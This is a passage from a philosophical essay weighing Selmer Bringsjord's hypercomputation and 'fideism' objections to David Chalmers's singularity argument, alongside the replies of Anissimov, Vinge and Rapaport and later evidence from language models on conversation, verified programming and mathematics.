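This is probably Bringsjord's best answer, but it would also imply that a very simple machine is as intelligent as Einstein. A universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, needs fewer than thirty rules. If Einstein was at M2, such a machine could carry out his program, given enough time and tape, but nobody would call its rules as intelligent as Einstein. The intelligence is in the program, and someone who could follow an AI++'s program might not have been able to write it.

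Chalmers's 2010 article also gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires only an ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as some kind of reasoning. To block this version, Bringsjord would have to name a useful ability that stops improving below the human level because of the Turing Limit. He doesn't identify one in his arguments about infinite formulas and busy beavers.

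Even so, the reply works only if people are at M2, or if their hypercomputing makes little difference to what they achieve. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and by dispositions to behave. Someone who could decide every case of the halting problem would have a disposition that no machine at M2 has. Such a person could settle any conjecture equivalent to the claim that some program never halts. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example, because a program can search for an exception and stop if it finds one. That would be a large advantage. But mathematicians have worked on Goldbach's conjecture since 1742 without settling it, which suggests that people don't have this ability.

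### Whether a Turing-level AI could build a hypercomputer

Chalmers also replies that M2 systems might be able to create M3 systems. He says computability theory rules this out only when the AI has nothing to work with but its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI could observe and manipulate them. It could use them to assemble a super-Turing machine by sending out a computable series of instructions.

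The infinite-time Turing machine of Hamkins and Lewis shows why "create" is ambiguous. Like an ordinary machine, it follows a finite table of rules, and a Turing machine can print the whole table for one that solves the halting problem. But a Turing machine cannot simulate that machine in general, because the contents of the tape at step ω depend on infinitely many earlier steps. An AI at M2 could therefore design a hypercomputer by writing out its complete rules. To build one, it would need hardware that can get past infinitely many steps, which programming cannot supply.

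Bringsjord's claim about creation is correct for software. An AI that rewrites its own code on an ordinary computer stays at M2 however often it does so, because one Turing machine could carry out the original program and all the rewriting. Many people imagine the singularity as a program improving itself in this way. If AI++ had to be at M3, that process could not produce it.

Bringsjord's best answer on hardware is that nobody knows of a natural process that would let a machine hypercompute. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) supports him, arguing that super-Turing machines are possible in theory but cannot be built in practice because the information they need is not computable. This overlooks that a machine can get information from its surroundings without computing it. Hardware that generates random bits from quantum events, if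 run forever, would almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine could. But that sequence wouldn't help, since a Turing machine with a supply of random bits still cannot reliably compute any function that an ordinary one cannot. An AI would need a physical process that is both uncomputable and informative, and none is yet known.

Bringsjord can't press this point far, because on his view such processes exist wherever there are people. A Turing-level program with robot arms could run a fertility clinic. The program would send out only computable signals, a surrogate mother would carry the embryo, and the baby would grow up to hypercompute. Bringsjord could object that the clinic only sets off a natural process that it neither designed nor understands, but Chalmers's AI doesn't have to do more than that. If people are at M3, the example shows that "M2 systems can never create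 M3 systems" cannot be a theorem about physical creation. It doesn't provide a route to AI++, because the child wouldn't be an artificial intelligence.

### Whether people are at M3

Chalmers sees little reason to put people at M3. He says that Bringsjord gives no argument for it in the 2012 paper and has elsewhere relied on Gödelian arguments, which Chalmers thinks fail. This is a little unfair. Bringsjord rejects Penrose's Gödelian argument, and Chalmers's reply doesn't discuss the arguments Bringsjord offered instead, although Bringsjord did call his busy beaver argument Gödelian. Bringsjord was also still defending the field of hypercomputation. His laboratory's publication list (RAIR Lab, 2022) includes a 2012 paper with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu called *The Myth of "The Myth of Hypercomputation"*. The quoted phrase is the title of a paper by Martin Davis.

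Bringsjord could answer more modestly that he doesn't have to prove that people hypercompute, because the possibility that they do leaves step 1 unproved. That answer would fit the word "brittle" in the 2012 paper's title. He and two co-authors made a similar point when they accused believers in the singularity of relying on faith. This is fair against anyone who is certain of step 1, but it does little to weaken Chalmers's position. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the view that people are at M3 and AI is limited to M2 can still be up to 90% confident that human-level AI is coming. Chalmers was only somewhat more than 50% confident of seeing it by 2100. To lower that figure much, Bringsjord would need evidence that people probably hypercompute.

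### Whether AI must stay at M2

Chalmers replies that even if Bringsjord had evidence that people are at M3, AI could be at M3 too. If people are part of nature, their intelligence would then depend on natural processes that no Turing machine can compute, and engineers might use the same processes in a machine. Chalmers says that Bringsjord's paper simply assumes that the resources for creating AI are limited to M2. He had made much the same point against Penrose in 2010. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on uncomputable quantum processes but is still a mechanical system, and the argument for a singularity doesn't require an AI to be a computer in the ordinary sense.

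Bringsjord can answer that this changes the subject. Researchers build AI on digital computers, and even some of his opponents define the field in terms of computation. Rapaport, for example, who argues that AI will succeed, describes it as the branch of computer science that investigates whether and how far cognition is computable. If cognition turned out to be uncomputable, AI in that sense would have failed, even if someone later grew an artificial brain.

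But a manufactured brain that could do physics and design better brains would start an intelligence explosion no matter which field produced it or what people called it. The distinction matters more for timing. If human-level intelligence requires hypercomputing, further progress with digital computers won't produce it, and engineers will have to start with a physical process that nobody has identified. The prediction "within centuries" would then be a guess about undiscovered physics. This version of the objection is much stronger than the claim that AI can never match people, but it only supports the conclusion that a singularity would be delayed.

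Bringsjord's own work also makes it awkward for him to insist on M2. *Superminds* urged researchers to try to build hypercomputers, and RAIR Lab's list includes a 2013 paper by Govindarajulu, John Licato and Bringsjord, *Small steps toward hypercomputation via infinitary machine proof verification and proof generation*. He presumably wouldn't work towards hypercomputing machines if he thought creating them was mathematically impossible.

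The remaining way to keep AI at M2 while people are at M3 is to say that people hypercompute with something outside nature, which *Superminds* allows. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, and he calls the claim that nonmechanical processes affect the brain perhaps the most important remaining resistance to step 1. He finds little evidence that such processes exist, or that engineers couldn't emulate them if they did, but he does not consider the matter entirely settled. If Bringsjord makes this claim, though, his objection depends very little on the Turing Limit. A nonphysical process that was essential to human intelligence and that nobody could copy would prevent human-level AI even if everything it did were Turing-computable.

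## The charge that belief in the singularity is faith, and the evidence since 2012

In 2012, Bringsjord published a second critique of Chalmers's argument with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a chapter of the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They leave open whether a singularity will happen, but they criticize people who expect one within a century. They call these people fideists, meaning that they hold a weighty belief with little or no evidence.

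Bringsjord and his co-authors compare the singularity with Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. They class both as weighty, unseen events that are far away in time, though they don't think the singularity is supernatural. Philosophers of religion have long argued about what could justify belief in such events, and Bringsjord's group applies the same standards to belief in the singularity.

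### The scale of evidence and the three standards

The paper uses a nine-level scale from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which runs from "certainly false" to "certain", with "counterbalanced" in the middle. The table shows the middle level and the four above it.

| Level | The authors' explanation or example |
|---|---|
| Certain | Truths of logic, 1 = 1, "I exist" |
| Evident | What a healthy person perceives, such as a cup on the desk |
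| Beyond reasonable doubt | Roughly what a US jury needs to convict someone of murder |
| Probable | One level better than evenly balanced |
| Counterbalanced | A rational person would not bet either way |

In "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic," a rationalist believes in a weighty, unseen event only if there is a formally valid deductive argument for it. Strong rationalists require the premises to be certain, moderate rationalists require them to be evident, and weak rationalists require only that they be probable. An empiricist requires normal sense perception of the event, perhaps combined with some deduction. A fideist believes in the event even though every argument for it has a premise that is no more reasonable to believe than to deny.

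Bringsjord and his co-authors are strong rationalists, which is a very demanding position. One of their examples of an event far away in time is the American Revolutionary War. Nobody alive saw it, and nobody can deduce it from "I exist" and the truths of logic, yet believing that it happened takes no faith. Historians and forecasters can only hope to meet the weak standard.

The weak standard, though, is too easy to meet. Suppose each of Chalmers's three steps has a 60% chance of being true, given the steps before it. Each step is then probable, but the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. A believer could therefore satisfy weak rationalism without being justified in expecting a singularity.

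### Where hypercomputation comes in

The authors take Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, and argue that it fails at each level of the scale.

To show that the premise that AI will reach the human level isn't certain, Bringsjord and his co-authors suppose that people are more powerful than Turing machines (they might, for instance, be infinite-time Turing machines), that AI works at the Turing level, and that the process of creating AI is also Turing-computable. These suppositions are consistent with one another and with mathematics, and together they imply that AI never reaches the human level. The premise therefore doesn't follow from the axioms of mathematics.

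This shows only that the premise is not a theorem, which is true of every prediction about the physical world, including that the sun will rise tomorrow. It doesn't show that the premise is uncertain even on the paper's own scale, where "I exist" is certain although no axiom of set theory implies it. The premise is uncertain because people can be wrong about the future. Chalmers gave odds for it and never called it certain.

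To show that the premise isn't beyond reasonable doubt, Bringsjord and his coauthors must do more than show that doubting it is consistent. A juror can consistently suppose that the defendant has a secret twin, but the doubt is reasonable only if there is some sign of a twin. They cite *Superminds* and say it isn't beyond reasonable doubt that believers in hypercomputing minds are wrong. Their doubt therefore depends on the book's arguments, which are weak.

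The authors extend this doubt to Chalmers's second and third premises, but the extension fails. The second premise says that if there is AI, there will be AI+. If people hypercompute and AI can't catch up, there will never be AI, so the first premise is false. But classical logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" part is false, so the second and third premises would still be true.

The authors based their case that the premise is neither evident nor probable on what AI could do in 2012. They saw no steady advance. They dated AI's beginnings to Aristotle's logic, more than two thousand years ago, and observed that machines still couldn't solve problems as well as a mediocre novice programmer. They could have made more of the earlier predictions they list. I. J. Good had expected the singularity by 2000, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, had expected it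 in 2021.

### Whether believers must explain the difference

Bringsjord and his co-authors concede that slow progress "isn't much of an argument", so they add another. For this argument they assume that people are carbon-based computing machines, so it doesn't depend on hypercomputation. They reason that anyone who knows that AI+ will probably be more intelligent than people must know what the difference in intelligence consists of. They searched believers' writings for an account of this difference and found none.

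But people often know there is a difference without knowing what it is. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster knows the grandmaster plays better, but couldn't say what the grandmaster sees in a position.

Bringsjord and his co-authors also accept as an answer only functions that AI+ could compute and people could not. If people are computing machines, no digital computer could meet this demand, since a patient person with enough paper can carry out its program. Einstein could not meet it either if he were compared with an average person.

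They anticipate the reply that a superhuman machine might solve harder cases of the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to "true" or "false". They answer that this would only be speed. But speed can come from a new idea as well as from faster hardware. A pupil who adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result finishes long before an equally quick-thinking pupil who adds them one at a time.

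Bringsjord and his coauthors have a point about the idea of a "level" of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking all minds on a single scale, and they expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If so, the claim that AI+ is at a higher level than humans may have no clear meaning. However, a machine could still be better than humans at everything that matters for designing its successor.

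### The replies by Anissimov and Vinge

The editors printed two short replies with the chapter. Michael Anissimov, a writer on futurism, quoted the three suppositions about hypercomputing and asked what basis the authors had for them. He appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. He wrote that decades of cognitive science suggest that the brain is in effect a massively parallel Turing machine. He suspected that the authors started from an intuition that people are special and then looked for arguments to support it, as others had once done for the immaterial soul.

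Anissimov also offered a proof of sorts: intelligence is a collection of "fuzzy algorithms", and by the Church-Turing thesis a Turing machine can compute anything algorithmic, so a Turing machine can compute intelligence. But the thesis concerns what can be done by following an algorithm, and it doesn't imply that brains follow one. Bringsjord denies the first premise, that intelligence is algorithmic. Anissimov supported it by saying that almost all cognitive scientists accept it, which is some evidence but not an argument. His better point is Occam's razor, because nobody has found anything in human behaviour that requires hypercomputation to explain it.

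Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay popularized the word "singularity", objected to the standards themselves. He wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. Science combines reasoning with experiments that rule out as much as possible as quickly as possible, but nobody can run such experiments on future technology. Planners therefore consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Vinge was content for some of the people involved to be a little fideistic, because entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less but also innovate less.

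Vinge also answered the demand for a difference between human-level and superhuman intelligence. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a machine that could pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation, and was then run much faster. He thought real superhuman intelligence would involve much more than speed. Bringsjord and his co-authors dismiss speed as unimportant, and Vinge agreed with them about the software of 2012. But he argued that a machine that did a century of a good physicist's work in a month would change the world, whatever philosophers called it. He admitted that the hard thing to accept is that a human-equivalent mind could run on a computer at all, which is the premise in dispute.

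### Toddlers and conversation

The authors wrote in 2012 that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of" any machine that tries to use natural language. In a 2011 abstract with the same title, Bringsjord and Bringsjord had made such observations a central part of their case, treating them as directly perceived facts that count against the singularity. By the same reasoning, machines that converse well should count in its favour.

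Computers can now hold a conversation. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) says that we have achieved the goal of a computer one can talk to, although he doesn't think its answers are trustworthy. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes a proposal for judging general intelligence by tiers of evidence. The lowest tier includes adequate conversation, which leading language models already manage, and the next includes gold medals at academic olympiads.

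Bringsjord was still making similar claims in the 2022 interview with Mind Matters. He said that a machine could not turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story unless it plagiarised one. He also gave a puzzle in which Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five. The machine must work out how many more they need to reach the seventh prime number, and explain why. He said there was "no chance". The answer is 9, because the seventh prime is 17. Leading chatbots can now do both tasks.

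### Automatic programming

The other empirical claim by Bringsjord and his co-authors was more precise. They wrote that no machine in 2012 could take a standard mathematical specification of an arbitrary function on the whole numbers and produce a program that computes it, even when the function was simple enough for an introductory class. For example, given the specification "f(n) is the largest whole number whose square is at most n", a student might write a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until the square is too big. Vinge thought that 2012 software could probably compete with people at this, and asked to hear more.

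The word "arbitrary" makes the test impossible for any Turing machine to pass in full. For any program P, consider the function that returns 1 for every input if P halts and 0 for every input if P runs forever. This function is constant, so a one-line program computes it. But a machine that always supplied the right program would solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. Nobody has shown that a person can pass the test in full either.

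Machines now do well on the kind of function that beginners meet. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write a program that satisfies each one, with a proof that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary English made little difference, so the models were working from the specifications.

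Professional programming has changed too. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These systems are far from building their own successors, but they are no longer worse at programming than a mediocre novice.

Bringsjord has since changed the test. In a 2024 interview on the podcast *Multiverses*, he accepted that ChatGPT might turn a rough description of a function into working code. He said the hard part is proving that a program is correct, or that two different programs compute the same function. No Turing machine can do this for every pair of programs, and he thinks it implausible that human experts who do it are "just getting lucky".

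Programmers don't need luck, because they don't face every pair of programs. They write code meant to be understandable, and they prove things about particular programs of this kind. Language models do the same when they supply the proofs that Bursuc and colleagues required. In the same interview, Bringsjord complained that universities have mostly stopped teaching the skill, so even someone with a computer science PhD may be unable to prove a simple program correct. This suggests that proving programs correct is a technique people learn rather than a sign that their brains exceed the Turing Limit.

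### The Riemann hypothesis and the thesis about minds

Bringsjord also told Mind Matters that AI had never made a meaningful contribution to mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

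Like Goldbach's conjecture, the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. The program checks an inequality about the divisors of each whole number in turn and stops if the inequality fails. Any special ability people may have to decide such cases didn't settle this one in 167 years, and a Turing-level system then helped to settle it.

A defender of hypercomputing minds can reply that the crucial ideas may have come from hypercomputing brains, since Alpöge guided the work and Claude learned from a vast amount of human writing. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But the writing that Claude learned from is finite. If a Turing machine can do mathematics at this level after reading what people have written,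 AI might match people's work even if people are all hypercomputers.

None of this refutes the thesis that people hypercompute. The proof is a finite text, and a Turing machine's success with it doesn't show how human brains work. Two systems can reach the same theorem by different processes, one of which might be uncomputable.

The thesis has lost some of its support, though. Bringsjord's 2009 paper *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* divided the evidence for it into abstract and empirical. The empirical evidence was that machines still failed two tests for telling them from people, as Descartes had predicted. He said that machines would never use language as people do to express their thoughts. He also said that however well they did some things, they would fail at others, because reason is a "universal instrument" while a machine needs a special arrangement for each action.

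A language model comes much closer to a universal instrument than anything available in 2009. Bringsjord could say it has no thoughts to express, or point to the odd gaps in its abilities. But those gaps keep shrinking, and they were never good evidence for hypercomputation, because a machine that fails at a task may just have a bad program.

### What Bringsjord has said since

Bringsjord has not changed his mind. On *Multiverses* he complained that he had heard people promise human-level AI since he was an undergraduate, and asked how long they could keep promising it. He granted that OpenAI's o1-preview model was "markedly better" at reasoning, but credited older methods of explicit logic and calculation rather than neural networks. Even if he was right, this doesn't support his thesis, because the older methods also run on ordinary computers.

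In the same interview, Bringsjord described an argument he once had with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. The functions on the whole numbers are uncountable, meaning that no list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on could include them all. The Turing-computable functions do fit on such a list, so they are a tiny fraction of the whole. Bringsjord finds it very odd that minds confined to this fraction could prove theorems about everything outside it. But the functions that infinite-time Turing machines compute also fit on a list, because each machine has a finite program. By Bringsjord's reasoning, it would be just as odd for a mind of that kind to prove theorems about the functions it can't compute.

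He added that people hypercompute unconsciously, without manipulating symbols, when they tax their minds enough. If so, the fact that nobody notices doing it doesn't count against the thesis, but the thesis is also harder to test.

His most important remark was that, as he had argued in a 1992 book, AI would become indistinguishable from people over finite intervals of time, except to expert judges, without ever having human-level intelligence. The 2012 chapter contains a similar concession in a footnote, which fits poorly with its use of toddlers as evidence. If Bringsjord expected machines to converse like people eventually, their failure to do so in 2012 was weak evidence against the possibility of human-level AI. The concession also grants nearly everything a believer in the singularity needs, because a research career is a finite interval, and a machine that was indistinguishable from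 a good AI researcher for that long could design better machines.

More recently he has put more weight on the claim that minds are not physical. In an interview with Mind Matters (2024), he agreed with philosophers who argue that thinking is immaterial, and wanted to build on their argument. On Mind Matters (2025), he discussed an argument about the nature of the person that his host connected with survival after death. On his website, which has a CV from May 2026, Bringsjord still recommends the 2004 modal argument as a "key warmup" for a forthcoming book on whether AI will match human intelligence.

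### Rapaport's demand for a proof

The website's description fits the debate book for which Rapaport drafted the "Yes" side in 2022. He argues that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument, like Turing's proof about the halting problem, could show that cognition is uncomputable. Because no such proof about cognition has won general acceptance, he sees no known logical reason to think that AI will fail, with a possible exception for conscious experience.

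Rapaport adds that AI doesn't have to work the way people do. For AI to succeed, the results of human thought must be computable, but the process in the brain need not be a computation. A mathematician's flash of intuition might be nothing like a program, but AI would still succeed if a program could reach the same theorem in another way.

Rapaport's demand for a proof is too strict in one respect. He observes that cognition is an informal notion, and that mathematicians can only prove things about notions that someone has made precise. Bringsjord already has the mathematics he needs, since everyone accepts that no Turing machine solves the halting problem. He lacks evidence that some person can solve it, which is a question about people rather than mathematics. A well-tested theory of neurons that included a usable uncomputable process would be strong evidence against Rapaport without being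 a proof.

A recent theorem shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about people from mathematics alone. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) calls an AI accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It proves that, under strict definitions, no AI can be accurate and trusted and also match people on every problem. The theorem doesn't place people above the Turing Limit, because the person in the proof succeeds by using the assumption that the AI is accurate, and a second computer with the same assumption could draw the same conclusion.

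Rapaport also answers the charge of fideism, with an argument adapted from the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam. They had defended the unity of science as a working hypothesis that scientists may tentatively accept for good reasons, without making an "act of faith". Rapaport takes the same attitude to AI. He still held this view in January 2026, when he wrote that AI, understood as the study of computable cognition, had only partly succeeded. Chalmers's cautious odds also treat AI as a working hypothesis. The charge of faith is fairer against people who announce a date for the singularity and treat its arrival as settled.
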